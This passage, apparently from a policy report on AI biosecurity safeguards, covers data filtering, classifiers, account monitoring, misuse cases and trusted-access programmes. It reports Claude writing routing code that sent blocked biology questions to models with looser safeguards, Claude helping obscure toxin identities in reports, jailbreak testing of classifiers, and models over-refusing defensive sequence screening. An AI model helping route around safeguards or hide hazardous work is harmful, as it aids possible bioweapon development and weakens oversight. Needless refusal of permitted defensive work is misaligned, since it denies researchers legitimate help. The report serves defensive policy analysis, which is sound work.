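| 0 | Nearly all biological data | Open, with optional monitoring |
| 1 | Sequences and structures from viruses that infect eukaryotes | Managed access, with logs and download limits |
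| 2 | Data on how viruses with pandemic potential in animals change hosts or escape detection | Accredited users |
| 3 | Data on how human viruses spread, cause disease or resist immunity and treatment | Approval of each use |
| 4 | Data on enhanced variants of viruses likely to cause human pandemics | Screening in advance, with the closest monitoring |

At the top two levels, researchers would work inside a secure computing environment. They would send their code to the data and take away only checked results, much as OpenSAFELY already lets researchers in England study health records. They could not take away a model trained on the most hazardous data. An independent Pathogen Data Board would write the rules, which would apply to both private and government-funded laboratories. Scientists would be guaranteed a decision within a set time and could appeal it. The restrictions would lift for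 any pathogen causing a serious outbreak, when fast sharing saves lives.

The proposal covers only new data. It would not withdraw the viral sequences that anyone can already use to retrain Evo 2, so level 1 would do little about known viruses. Levels 3 and 4 look more promising because they cover many measurements that laboratories have not yet made and that are expensive to produce. In Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026), Guerra similarly worries more about open data and tools, including those from universities, than about drug companies, which already restrict their data.

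Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that some models predict how well viruses will do from sequences alone. If models could generally do this, restricting laboratory measurements would achieve less than they hope. Maiwald and colleagues offer some reassurance, since their models needed data from a family of viruses to become good at predicting its sequences and did not readily generalise from other families. But Maiwald is an author of both papers, so the second is not an independent check on the first.

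### Supplied text, permitted biology and lost research

A model that never learned a fact can still use it when someone provides it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models did well when given the relevant abstract with each question. A model connected to a search engine can retrieve such text without a user supplying it. Adding circuit breaking made the models worse at using the abstracts, so filtering and circuit breaking complement each other, although no combination of safeguards the team tried withstood every attack.

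They reply that uplift would then be small, since the user could have searched without the model. This is right for a single fact on a single page, but less convincing for a novice who needs help understanding a technical paper or combining several. The computer-based trials found large gains on that kind of task.

A capable model might also use the biology left in its training data to work out some of what the filter removed. A filter aimed at weapons leaves in the ordinary skills of harmless research, such as growing cells, assembling DNA and diagnosing failed experiments. Maiwald and colleagues found a limited version of this effect. After extra training on laboratory measurements of only non-viral proteins, their filtered protein model closed 63% of its original gap on one set of viral tests and 33% on another. It still lagged behind an unfiltered model given the same extra training.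 Anthropic suggests that some dangerous abilities may be so entangled with general knowledge that no method can separate them cleanly.

A broader filter would make models less useful for research into vaccines and disease. *Deep Ignorance* found no damage to ordinary biology, but its test left out virology and medical genetics because they overlapped too much with the hazardous topics. A vaccine researcher would be most likely to notice a loss in those subjects. The protein models were filtered to make them perform worse on viruses, which would hinder people designing antiviral drugs as well as attackers.

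Developers of hosted models can avoid much of this by giving everyone a filtered model and letting trusted users connect it to a library of the removed papers, as O'Brien and colleagues suggest. This works because a filtered model can still use text supplied to it, which is otherwise a weakness of filtering. RAND likewise favours managed access over blanket prohibition. Open-weight developers cannot tell users apart in this way, so they have to choose one level of knowledge for everyone. The severity of the potential harm is a reason for caution in that choice, but a very broad filter would be hard to justify while reversing it costs so little.

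### What an auditor could verify

Outsiders currently have little information for checking how developers filter training data. O'Brien and colleagues found that several leading developers mention filtering out harmful content, but none says precisely what it removed, how much it removed, what method it used, or how it judged success. OpenAI, for example, wrote in the model card for its 2025 open-weight model that it had filtered out harmful content, especially "hazardous biosecurity knowledge". Stella Biderman, a co-author of *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune (2025) that companies stay silent about their training data to protect trade secrets and avoid copyright claims.

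An auditor with confidential access could check the filtering much more thoroughly. The auditor could read the developer's written definition of hazardous material and the filter's settings to see what the developer meant to remove. The auditor could also have biologists label a fresh set of documents, run the filter on them, and count the hazardous documents it missed and the harmless ones it caught. To confirm that the developer trained on the filtered data, the auditor would need the training logs and a digital fingerprint of the dataset recorded when training began. Data added later needs the same checks, because developers often finish training with a smaller collection rich in scientific material, which a filter applied only to the main dataset would miss.

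Such an audit creates a risk, because anyone who obtained the collected documents could use them to retrain the model on what was removed. O'Brien and colleagues withheld the documents they had removed for safety reasons. An auditor should inspect the documents on the developer's premises, and the developer needs a good reason to keep them afterwards.

None of these checks can prove that no hazardous document got through, so the auditor should also test the finished model. For an open-weight model, that means trying to retrain it before release. Retraining costs little, which makes filters weak but also makes this test affordable. Yet *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between 2025 and April 2026 and found that only one met all four of the evaluation approaches it proposes,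 while most met none.

Developers also have no common definition of what to filter. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists shared filters for weapons-related content and unlearning that survives retraining as research priorities. A shared filter would let auditors judge every company by the same standard, but a mistake in the filter would affect every company, and correcting that mistake in a finished model could mean training the model again from the start.

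A government could set a performance-based rule instead of prescribing a filter. The rule would require an open-weight model to score below a set limit on tests of hazardous biology after a set amount of retraining. Officials would have to decide what score is low enough, and Maiwald and colleagues note that no benchmark for protein models yet connects test scores to biological risk.

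## Blocking harmful requests and monitoring accounts

A company that hosts its own model can respond to dangerous requests as they arrive, whatever the model learned in training. It can refuse a request, block it with a classifier or close the user's account. It can change these safeguards more quickly than training data, because replacing a classifier doesn't require retraining the model. But it has to distinguish attackers from scientists, often from a few lines of text.

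### From a request to a referral

When a user asks a hosted model about a virus, an input classifier may check the question before the model answers. If the classifier allows the question, the model may still decline it, because the developer has trained it on examples of requests to refuse. If the model answers, an output classifier checks the reply as it appears and can stop it partway. Some newer systems use a single classifier that checks the reply together with the question, because the meaning of a reply often depends on what the user asked.

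A conversation can sometimes continue after a block. Anthropic redirects biology questions blocked on Claude Fable 5 to Claude Opus 5, a less capable model, according to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes classifiers that monitor the model's internal activity and pause the reply for a second check if something harmful seems to be coming. OpenAI also trains the model's refusals separately from the classifiers so that the two are less likely to make the same mistakes.

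Account monitoring looks for patterns that a single message cannot show, such as repeated blocks or links to banned accounts. OpenAI can switch Astra to a stricter setting for users it considers high-risk, in which the model refuses a wider range of biology questions. A person may then read the conversations. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* explains that its investigators establish what the user was doing and, if the evidence allows, who the user is. They ban the accounts and use what they learned to improve the safeguards. Anthropic sometimes shares its findings with other companies or the authorities.

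OpenAI does not expect any one layer to stop everything. It reasons that an attacker would need tailored help with one problem after another, so a single bad answer matters less than continued access. Suppose a classifier misses one dangerous request in ten and a project needs ten dangerous answers. If the misses were independent, the chance of all ten requests getting through on the first try would be one in ten billion. In practice, a person who finds an approach that works can use it again, so the misses are not independent. Developers therefore worry most about universal jailbreaks, which work on most forbidden questions in a subject. Closing accounts limits how many attempts one person gets.

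### Missed threats and blocked research

A classifier's false-positive rate is the share of harmless requests it blocks, and its false-negative rate is the share of dangerous requests it misses. Moving the cut-off lowers one rate but raises the other, so lowering both requires a more accurate classifier.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a service receives a million biology questions a day and 100 of them are dangerous. At one cut-off, the classifier misses 10% of the dangerous questions and blocks 1% of the harmless ones, so it blocks 90 dangerous questions and about 10,000 harmless ones. A stricter cut-off that misses 2% and blocks 5% would block eight more dangerous questions and about 40,000 more harmless ones.

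If a reviewer needed ten minutes for each blocked question, the first setting would create nearly 1,700 hours of work a day and the second more than 8,300. Reviewers would have to choose which accounts to examine by their overall pattern of activity, because a single block is very weak evidence against the user.

Anthropic went to one extreme of this trade-off in June 2026, when it released Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. Anthropic says the alternative was to delay the model for weeks or months. In August it replaced the classifier after rewriting the rules for what to block, consulting experts and retraining on new examples. In its tests, the change cut biology-related switches from Fable 5 to Opus 5 by about 85%. This mainly helps students, clinicians and people with everyday health questions. The new classifier still blocks virology, toxicology and molecular design,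 so Anthropic says Fable 5 is not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

Anthropic checked that the new classifier still generally caught harmful and dual-use research, but its announcement gives no false-negative rate to weigh against the 85% figure.

Wrongful blocks affect specialists most because their ordinary questions resemble dangerous ones. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) tested an early version of Anthropic's system, which wrongly flagged 1.5% of questions from a general chemistry test but 26% from an expert-level one. Larger classifiers generally made fewer of these mistakes at the same level of protection, so part of the problem was the classifiers' limited capability in chemistry.

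Better understanding of proteins will not prevent all of a classifier's errors, because a protein's properties do not show why someone wants it. *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026) examined the errors of an academic protein classifier. The three proteins it wrongly flagged all had a clear use in medicine or basic research, but they came from tick saliva or from bacteria that can cause disease. The dangerous proteins it missed were ambiguous in the same way.

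### What the published tests found

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared four versions of Anthropic's system. The researchers tested chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear topics together, so there is no separate figure for biology. Testers competing for bounties looked for a single method that would get detailed answers to eight forbidden questions. The researchers counted a serious failure when a method worked on more than five questions, with each answer at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's. A language model graded the answers.

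| System | Computing cost relative to the earlier design | Serious failures found | Share of real traffic flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design, separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| One classifier reading question and reply together | 150% | 2 in 226,000 attempts | 0.038% |
| Small classifier first, larger one for suspicious cases | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 attempts | 0.036% |
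| Final version | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 attempts | 0.050% |

The final version needs little extra compute because its first stage reuses calculations that the protected model already makes. It sends about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier. OpenAI's *Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* also describes a classifier that reasons through a written policy. Running it on everything would be too slow and take too much compute, so OpenAI uses smaller classifiers to select which content it checks.

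Testers got past every version to some degree, but none found a method that worked on all eight questions against the final version. The improvement in safety is less certain than the reduction in cost. At the earlier design's failure rate, 198,000 attempts would be expected to produce three or four serious failures, but there would still be a roughly 12% chance of finding one or none. Testers in the later rounds also faced different questions and payment rules.

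To measure wrongful blocks, Cunningham and colleagues ran the final version in the background on a month of real traffic. It flagged one request in 2,000. Some of those flags may have been correct, so the false-positive rate could be lower. But few people ask about advanced biology, so the rate for specialists could be much higher than the overall rate. If one request in 500 concerned advanced biology and every flag fell on those requests, the system would flag a quarter of them. The researchers did find that the low-compute first-stage method, tested alone, flagged more harmless scientific requests than the larger classifiers did.

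OpenAI measured Astra's trained refusals without any classifiers. On prompts seeking severe biological or chemical harm, Astra scored 0.998 for safe replies, up from 0.943 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But on harmless prompts, the score for avoiding needless refusals fell from 0.989 to 0.978. If these scores are rates, unsafe replies fell from 57 to 2 per thousand, while needless refusals doubled from 11 to 22 per thousand. This seems a good trade-off when the possible harm is so large. The prompts came partly from synthetic examples and deliberate attacks, so neither score measures performance in ordinary use.

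Refusals can also obstruct defensive work. *BioFirewall* (2026) reports a test in which researchers asked three Claude models to screen biological sequences for hazards. Claude Sonnet 5 refused to assess 82.8% of the toxins and 37.6% of the harmless sequences. Claude Opus 4.8 refused 76.4% of the toxins and 6.6% of the harmless sequences, and Claude Haiku 4.5 refused none. Sonnet and Opus refused toxins more often than harmless sequences, but a model that refuses to assess a toxin has not identified it. Counting refusals as detections, instead of leaving them out, changed the apparent detection rate by a factor of about ten, so readers of such tests need to know which method the testers used.

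### Five biological cases

Tests cannot show who tries to use a model for dangerous work. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes five biological cases from its own service. As far as Anthropic knows, no other company has published evidence of this kind. None of the cases involved its Fable or Mythos models. Anthropic withheld the names of the institutions and countries and does not claim that the scientists intended harm.

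In May 2026, a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have altered chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus that causes fever and severe pain, to study changes in how it spreads and evades immunity. The application suggested the researchers were civilians, but they planned to do the work at a military institute. Anthropic investigated because of this combination, even though the classifier appeared to have blocked every related exchange.

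The investigation uncovered a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to American models from countries where Anthropic offers no service. Its developers had set up another company's model to answer sensitive questions that Claude would refuse. Anthropic banned the accounts, worked with partners to take down the networks that carried the traffic, and informed the affected AI companies and government authorities.

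The operator regained access within days and soon resumed developing the platform under new identities. The platform now sent biology questions to models with looser safeguards. Claude wrote much of the code for this routing because the developers presented the task as a way to reduce unnecessary refusals. Claude also helped edit chikungunya project documents, which described the changes to the virus mainly as losses of function. Anthropic infers from these documents that the research had gone beyond a funding proposal.

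Also in May, Anthropic found a researcher using Claude to plan research on how highly pathogenic avian influenza adapts to mammals and causes severe disease beyond the airways. Such viruses have killed roughly half of people with confirmed infections but do not yet spread efficiently from person to person. The researcher concealed their identity and location and exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks, covering study design, data analysis and writing.

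Anthropic's classifiers block this subject on its stronger models, so all the work was done on Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, which belong to its weakest class. Anthropic estimates that the help was limited and mainly clerical. That may understate it, since the models helped with ideas and study design, although the company says neither can do biology research at an expert level. The plan was at an early stage, but the research group probably had physical samples of the virus.

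The third account was a relay that served more than a dozen unrelated customers. One customer used Opus 5 to draft a complete grant application in about an hour on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes the viruses behind smallpox and mpox. The model supplied the central hypothesis, the experimental design and the statistical plan. The classifier did not block the work because the stated aim was to weaken the virus, but the same knowledge could help someone preserve or strengthen the virus's ability to evade immunity. Opus 5 also takes over when Fable 5's classifier blocks a question, so a user switched to this less capable model can still get substantial help on any topic its own safeguards allow.

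The last two cases involved toxins, which do not spread from person to person. One researcher built a catalogue of venom molecules and software to optimise them. The stated aim was to find painkillers, antidepressants and other treatments, but the catalogue also included molecules that could paralyse. The other researcher redesigned toxins on a computer for a national research programme and asked Claude to keep the identities of a bacterial toxin and some viral proteins vague in progress reports. The biology classifier barely interfered with either project. Anthropic says this was by design, because the classifier is meant to keep novices away from known weapons that could cause a catastrophe. The company banned both accounts for using Claude from unsupported regions.

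Anthropic could not establish what any of these people intended. A researcher might write a vague progress report to hide a weapons project or to protect unpublished results. A military institute might want a more dangerous virus, or a vaccine for its soldiers. The researchers themselves may not know what their work is for. The Soviet Union's secret weapons programme, Biopreparat, employed thousands of scientists, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive research.

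### Evidence about detection and evidence about weapons

The cases show that classifiers can restrict help with the subjects they cover, and that a blocked request can lead to a useful investigation. But users often continued their work elsewhere. The influenza researcher used weaker Claude models, and the operator of the chikungunya platform turned to another company. Bans slowed the operator by only a few days. Anthropic said it banned the users in the toxin cases because of their location, so a researcher doing identical work in a supported country might have kept the account.

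The cases are much weaker evidence about weapons. Anthropic reports no attempt to build one, and there is no comparison group for measuring uplift. The company also chose its most notable examples, so they do not show how common such work is. A broader search of 30 days of activity linked to institutions in adversarial states found about 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, though some had notable dual-use potential. Anthropic does not present the cases as a sign that an AI-assisted biological threat is imminent.

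Outsiders cannot check Anthropic's account because the company withheld the details needed to do so. Anthropic also concludes that the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological capabilities is through trusted access, a kind of programme it already runs. The evidence supports part of this conclusion, since a classifier that sees only a technical question cannot reliably infer the user's purpose, and information about the user might help.

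### How harmless requests can form a dangerous project

Most of the work in a dangerous project consists of ordinary tasks, such as summarising papers, cleaning data and writing funding applications. Each task is harmless when most people do it, and the danger comes from combining them for a harmful purpose. In one of the clearest examples in Anthropic's report, which comes from outside biology, a buyer in Russia used Claude to obtain goods with military uses through other countries. The individual requests, such as price enquiries and supplier searches, looked mundane. A classifier that reads one request at a time would have little reason to block any of them.

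Repeated checks catch more of these projects, at least within one conversation. *A Blind Spot in Alignment* tested a classifier on attacks that spread a harmful aim over several messages. The classifier had no memory of earlier messages, yet it flagged 51.1% of the attacks at the first message and 97.8% by the third. Repeated checks also create more chances for false alarms in harmless conversations. If a classifier wrongly flagged 1% of harmless messages, and its errors were independent, about a quarter of harmless 30-message conversations would be flagged at least once.

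A project can also extend over weeks and several accounts. Account monitoring can connect one user's sessions, but it works less well when the user has many accounts or when one account serves many people, as the relay in the orthopoxvirus case did. Reviewers may then see a pattern that doesn't match any one person's activity.

No company can see all of a project that uses several companies' models. Anthropic describes a network of fraudulent dating apps that used Claude for conversations and other companies' models for suggested replies and images. Splitting the work hindered detection more in the chikungunya case, where the most sensitive questions went to another developer, which may not have known about the military institute or the grant application. Anthropic knew about both but could not see the other developer's answers.

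### Sharing signals between companies and with governments

Companies could put these fragments together by sharing what they knew. A developer that received a warning could search its own records for the same operator and might find the questions that Claude had refused. Anthropic warned other AI companies after the chikungunya investigation, but the operator's rapid return suggests that one round of warnings and bans achieves little. Companies would need to keep exchanging information as the operator changed accounts.

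For the dating network, Anthropic published web domains and a network address that any company could look for in its records. It published nothing comparable for the biological cases, partly because identifying the scientists or their laboratories could expose them to harm. Withholding these details is reasonable when nobody has shown that the scientists are dangerous, but a developer that received no private warning can do little with the public report.

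Such sharing is largely at a company's discretion, and concern about antitrust law may discourage it. A legal duty to report could make warnings more dependable, but the law would need to define carefully what triggers a report. If every block led to a report, the service in the earlier example would send the authorities about 10,000 harmless questions a day. A better rule would require a report only after a human investigator had found several serious signs together, such as a concealed identity and persistent requests for restricted help.

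Governments could gain a great deal from such reports. Anthropic argues that AI companies see activity that governments cannot, and that early warning could prompt policy action or, in extreme cases, law enforcement. It says the researcher who redesigned toxins inadvertently disclosed secrets useful for defence. The same example shows the risk to privacy. Scientists give models their unpublished ideas and research plans, and a company that reads this material for safety could pass it to a government that wants it for other purposes. A foreign scientist could reasonably regard this as intelligence gathering.

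Mistakes also do more harm when companies share lists of suspected users. If one developer wrongly suspects a virologist, the virologist loses one tool, but a shared list could shut them out of every leading model. Companies could reduce this harm by sharing the evidence as well as the name, letting each recipient decide for itself, and giving the user a way to appeal. Entries should also expire unless someone renews them.

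Developers need records to monitor accounts over time, but some business customers have zero-data-retention agreements, under which the developer does not keep the content of their requests. These agreements protect trade secrets and patients' information, but they limit what investigators can reconstruct. Anthropic reports that after the bans, users of the chikungunya platform continued to reach Claude through partners with such agreements. It now considers basic data retention necessary for safe access to advanced biology.

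OpenAI has run into a related limit when monitoring Astra for unauthorised actions by the model itself. Some requests arrive without a lasting conversation identifier, so the system cannot link them into a sequence or automatically pause the conversation. Misuse investigators would have similar trouble linking requests without these identifiers.

A developer could keep records only for accounts that use advanced biological capabilities, and delete those records after a fixed period. Most customers would then keep their privacy, and investigators could still see how a suspicious project developed. If the developer kept records only after a classifier flagged a request, it would not have the earlier, harmless-looking requests that might explain the flag. Under either policy, some users would probably move to open-weight models.

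## Know-your-customer checks and tiered access

A classifier can detect a question about influenza proteins without identifying whether it came from a vaccine company or an anonymous stranger. Know-your-customer (KYC) checks provide some of this information. A company verifies who a customer is and why they want a service, then monitors whether their conduct is consistent with that. A developer can then keep strict biology filters for the public and relax them for vetted scientists. KYC is still a direct control, because it determines who may use a capability, but it restricts legitimate research less than blocking everyone would. How much protection it gives depends on how well companies can judge their customers.

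### From application to renewal

Suppose a university virologist wants to use a hosted model to help design a vaccine. The company hosting the model first checks the virologist's identity, perhaps by comparing a passport with a live photograph. This check makes it harder to apply under a false name, but it doesn't establish what the virologist intends.

The company then confirms that the university exists, that the virologist works there and that whoever signs the agreement has the authority to do so. A university email address is weak evidence of any of this, because former staff may keep theirs and outsiders may steal one.

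The company also has to establish what the virologist wants access for. An answer like "designing a vaccine against seasonal influenza, until next June" lets reviewers check whether later requests fit the stated purpose, which they couldn't do with "biology research" because it would cover almost any request. The company uses these answers to set an access tier, which might allow detailed help with influenza proteins but still block requests to make a virus spread more easily.

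Once the virologist starts work, the company monitors whether the account is being used for its stated purpose. Questions about an unrelated toxin could mean misuse, a stolen password or simply a new project, so the company should ask the virologist before closing the account. At the end of the agreed period, the company decides whether to renew or revoke access, since the virologist may have left the university and no longer work under its biosafety committee.

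### What the banking record supports

Know-your-customer (KYC) checks come from banking. *Know Your Scientist* (Feldman, Feldman and Anton, 2026) proposes similar checks for biological AI models, based on anti-money-laundering rules. Banks verify each customer's identity, refuse people and organisations on sanctions lists, and look more closely at higher-risk customers. They also monitor transactions for suspicious patterns. Staff usually review a transaction that triggers an alert and may let it go ahead. Banks report suspicious activity to the authorities.

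Feldman and colleagues point out that banks do all this while payment systems continue to process huge numbers of transactions. This is good evidence that a large industry can run such checks and keep operating, but it isn't evidence that the checks prevent much crime, or that the crime they prevent justifies the burden on banks and on the customers they wrongly turn away. They call the financial model "proven" but give no estimate of either.

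Such estimates are hard to make because successful money laundering leaves no official record. The number of suspicious-activity reports is a poor substitute, because a bank that fears a fine can report every odd payment, and the total will rise even if the authorities catch no more launderers. An AI company could make the same mistake by measuring safety by the number of applicants it rejects.

Monitoring is also harder in biology than in banking. Banks can learn from many confirmed cases of fraud, but Anthropic's published biological cases include no confirmed attempt to build a weapon. A money launderer generally has to keep moving money, while someone with strong laboratory skills might need a model's help only a few times.

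In other respects, AI companies have an easier task than banks. A bank has to guess the reason for a payment, while an AI company can read the customer's questions. Far fewer people need help with advanced virology than need a bank account, so an AI company can examine each applicant more carefully. A wrongful refusal is also less damaging, at least for someone who can still use the ordinary version of the model.

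### Institutions that vouch for researchers

Under the proposal by Feldman and colleagues, a researcher applies for access through their own institution instead of directly to the company that hosts the model. The institution confirms the researcher's identity and role, judges whether the proposed use is legitimate and vouches for them. The host keeps a list of institutions it trusts to do this, which could include universities, government laboratories, hospitals and companies. When choosing institutions, the host might look for a biosafety committee or a good compliance record.

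Hosts would automatically refuse anyone on the American government's lists of sanctioned people, terrorist organisations and restricted trading partners, and anyone with a conviction under biological weapons laws. For everyone else, the requirements would rise with the danger of the model. A small protein model might be available to most recognised institutions, while a model that can design whole genomes might be open to only a few with strong oversight.

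This vouching is the first of the proposal's three tiers, which are layers of protection rather than levels of access. In the second, software compares the model's outputs with known pathogens and hazardous functions. If it flags an output that the user's stated purpose does not explain, the host can freeze the output while someone reviews it. In the third, the host tracks an account's behaviour over weeks or months and sends the account for human review once enough warning signs accumulate.

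The Federal Select Agent Program, which regulates dangerous pathogens in the United States, already divides responsibility in a similar way. The government decides which agents to regulate and assesses the security risk of individuals, while registered laboratories control day-to-day access. Feldman and colleagues argue that hosts could adopt their scheme immediately through terms of service, with no new law. The government could later make the scheme a condition of research grants, or vet the users of the riskiest models itself.

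The penalty for misuse is loss of access. An institution that repeatedly vouched for problematic users could lose access for all its researchers, and hosts would share lists of excluded people and institutions so that those excluded could not move to another host. This gives a university a strong reason to vet carefully, but perhaps also a reason to stay quiet when it discovers a problem. If reporting one student's misuse could end access for 500 colleagues, some administrators would deal with the student privately. A host could reduce this temptation by promising not to punish institutions that report misuse promptly.

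### Whether checking users works better than checking content

Feldman and colleagues argue that hosts should shift from inspecting content to verifying users, because nobody can reliably predict from a protein's sequence whether it is dangerous. Comparison with known pathogens misses designs that don't resemble any of them. A host can verify a user's identity much more reliably than it can predict what a new protein will do.

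But the proposal still depends on screening the sequences that users generate. In one of the paper's examples, a vaccine researcher and a specialist in mitochondria, the structures that supply cells with energy, both generate sequences resembling viral proteins. The host clears the vaccine researcher but investigates the mitochondria specialist, whose stated project has no obvious need for viral proteins. This is a sensible use of information about the user, but the software first has to detect that the sequences look viral. If the design were too novel for the software to recognise, knowing the user's purpose would not reveal the mismatch.

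Information about users therefore seems most useful for interpreting warnings about content. According to The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’*, Anthropic says that bad actors disguise dangerous requests as ordinary research. User information could make this harder, because a reviewer can check the story against a verified affiliation, although a bad actor could also invent a respectable purpose on the application form.

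The five biological cases that Anthropic published in September 2026 provide a rough test of know-your-customer checks. The influenza researcher had concealed their identity and location, so a proper identity check might have stopped the work at sign-up. The chikungunya project would have been harder to stop this way, because the military institute involved might well have vouched for the scientists. That investigation began only after a content check blocked a request. One of the toxin projects belonged to a national research programme, whose managers would presumably have endorsed it.

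On this evidence, user checks work best against people who depend on anonymity and worst when an institution supports the dangerous work. We cannot tell from these cases how often either situation arises. Feldman and colleagues report no experiment, though a developer could run one fairly easily. The developer could give two groups of reviewers the same flagged conversations, tell only one group each user's verified employer and purpose, and use the judgement of a panel that had all the facts to count each group's mistakes.

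The case for checking users is strongest for biological AI models, but many of these are open, so know-your-customer checks can't control who uses them. Feldman and colleagues conclude that the scheme can work only if developers do not release the tools as open source. That would be a much bigger change for academic biology than filling in an access form.

### Fewer users and fewer false alarms

Vetting can also make monitoring manageable. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a service has 1,000,000 users, of whom 10 are malicious, and a monitor that catches 90% of the malicious users and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. The monitor would correctly flag 9 users and wrongly flag about 10,000, so a flagged user would have less than a one-in-a-thousand chance of being malicious. The company could not reasonably ban people on such evidence, and it would struggle to investigate every flagged user.

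Now suppose the company first vets its users and gives only 20,000 of them full access to advanced biology. At the same 1% error rate, false alarms among them fall to about 200. Investigators could look at each one properly, perhaps by calling the user's institution.

False alarms fall from 10,000 to 200 entirely because there are fewer users to monitor. The same fall would happen if the company chose the 20,000 users at random, but a flagged user would then be no more likely to be malicious than before. The security benefit depends on how many of the 10 malicious users the vetting keeps out. If two get through, the monitor will catch 1.8 of them on average, and roughly one flagged user in 112 will be malicious. If all 10 get through, the share rises to about one in 23 because there are more attackers to find, so a high share of true alarms may mean that the vetting has failed.

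The 1% error rate is probably too optimistic for vetted users, because most would be specialists, whose harmless questions set off classifiers more often than other people's. If the monitor wrongly flagged 10% of vetted users, the company would have about 2,000 false alarms to investigate. Knowing each user's stated purpose should reduce this number, since a vaccine researcher's questions about viral proteins need not raise an alarm.

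Vetting takes time too. If each application took two hours to vet, 20,000 would take 40,000 hours. If each alarm also took two hours to review, reducing the number from 10,000 to 200 a month would save 19,600 hours a month, and the total time saved would exceed the time spent on vetting after just over two months. This assumes that the company can leave alarms among the other 980,000 users to automatic filters, which is reasonable only if the restricted version they use is much less helpful to an attacker.

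### What the companies' programmes require

AI companies already run programmes with many of these steps. OpenAI, which has published the most detail, offers scientists more than one route to its general models. Its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* gives selected institutions fuller answers on topics with both helpful and harmful uses, but still blocks help with weaponisation. Before granting access, OpenAI considers an institution's biosafety and security controls and its planned work.

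OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, the form and contract for a similar programme, requires applicants to prove their identity, affiliation and authority to apply, and to describe a purpose that fits their institution's mission. On the form, the organisation declares that it has channels for reporting misconduct, basic controls against misuse by insiders and a named person who oversees access. The organisation must notify OpenAI within 24 hours if it suspects misuse or unauthorised access. False statements on the form breach the contract, and OpenAI can suspend or end access at its sole discretion.

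These are largely the organisation's own declarations, so their reliability depends on how often OpenAI uses its right to ask for more documents. The contract also makes most customers cover third-party claims that result from breaking the terms. This gives universities a reason to supervise their staff, but few could pay for the damage done by an outbreak.

GPT-Rosalind is a family of models that OpenAI built for life sciences research. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) describes a test on unpublished RNA sequences, run with the gene-therapy company Dyno Therapeutics. The best of ten submissions from the model ranked above the 95th percentile of human experts at predicting what the sequences would do. Taking the best of ten overstates the model's typical performance, but the result gives some idea of what people without access are missing.

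OpenAI launched the model in April 2026 for qualified business customers in the United States and opened it to eligible organisations worldwide in September. During the preview, the company required a government ID check and basic business information, according to OpenAI's *Request access*. Organisations also had to limit access to people with an approved need and withdraw it promptly when that need ended.

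The programme now has two levels of access, Discovery and Research, according to OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*. Discovery covers everyday work such as reviewing papers, analysing data and planning experiments. Research is for frontier biology, includes the newer GPT-6 Rosalind Research model, and requires a further review. Approval covers a particular organisation and workspace, so approving one laboratory does not give the rest of its university access. Customers may not share passwords or build the model into a product for outsiders.

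OpenAI monitors Discovery users more strictly than Research users. This makes sense if the further review of Research users removes most of the risk. But Research users have the most capable models, so the lighter monitoring would make misuse easier for an insider who had passed the review.

A related programme gives free access to teams working on defences against outbreaks. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* names Fourth Eon Biosecurity, which builds screening systems for DNA orders, among the first participants. OpenAI has also extended access to selected American and allied government partners, and to the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which works on faster vaccine development. On the application form in OpenAI's *Rosalind Biodefense Program*, applicants state who will do what, when and where, and answer questions on biosecurity and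 access controls. OpenAI favours projects that plan to share their results widely. Sharing widely is usually good for public health, but it means reviewers need to consider who else could use a finished tool as well as who is building it.

Anthropic tiers access by varying the safeguards on one model instead of building a specialised model. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are the same model, as their predecessors were, according to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*. The public version, Fable 5.1, still redirects life sciences research questions to weaker models. Mythos 5.1 answers such questions for members of a Life Sciences Verification Program, with its other safeguards still on. Anthropic enrolled the first members in partnership with the US government, and at launch in September 2026 the program admitted only American organisations.

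The company's equivalent programme for cybersecurity was further along and was already taking applications for reduced-safeguard versions of some less capable models. Anthropic had also begun to let all Fable 5.1 users look for software vulnerabilities, while still blocking the development of attacks that exploit them. Biology has no equally clear line between acceptable and dangerous uses, so access has to depend more on who the user is.

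Google DeepMind has published much less. Its *Our approach to bioresilience* (2026) announces that the company is giving trusted researchers its latest AI systems to speed up work on vaccines and other countermeasures, but does not define a trusted researcher. Axios' *Google bets that AI can stop bioweapons* (2026) reports that governments and biosecurity partners will also get wider access. Separately, Google Cloud says that all 17 US National Laboratories have an accelerated access programme that begins with AI co-scientist, a system for developing hypotheses.

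| Programme | Eligibility | Monitoring and data retention | Ending access |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Trusted Access for Biology Research | Verified organisations with a suitable research purpose | Customers report suspected misuse within 24 hours; the terms set no retention period | OpenAI can suspend or terminate it at its discretion |
| OpenAI: GPT-Rosalind | Approved organisations worldwide; a separate academic plan for US universities only | Stricter monitoring for Discovery than for Research; approval does not switch on zero data retention | During the preview, organisations had to withdraw users' access promptly |
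| OpenAI: Rosalind Biodefense | Qualified teams worldwide with a defensive project | The form asks about biosecurity and access controls | The application page sets no separate terms |
| Anthropic: Life Sciences Verification Program | Vetted professionals; only US organisations at launch | Safeguards designed for professional research; the announcement gives no retention period | The announcement gives no terms |
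| Google DeepMind: access for trusted researchers | The announcement gives no criteria | The announcement gives no terms | The announcement gives no terms |

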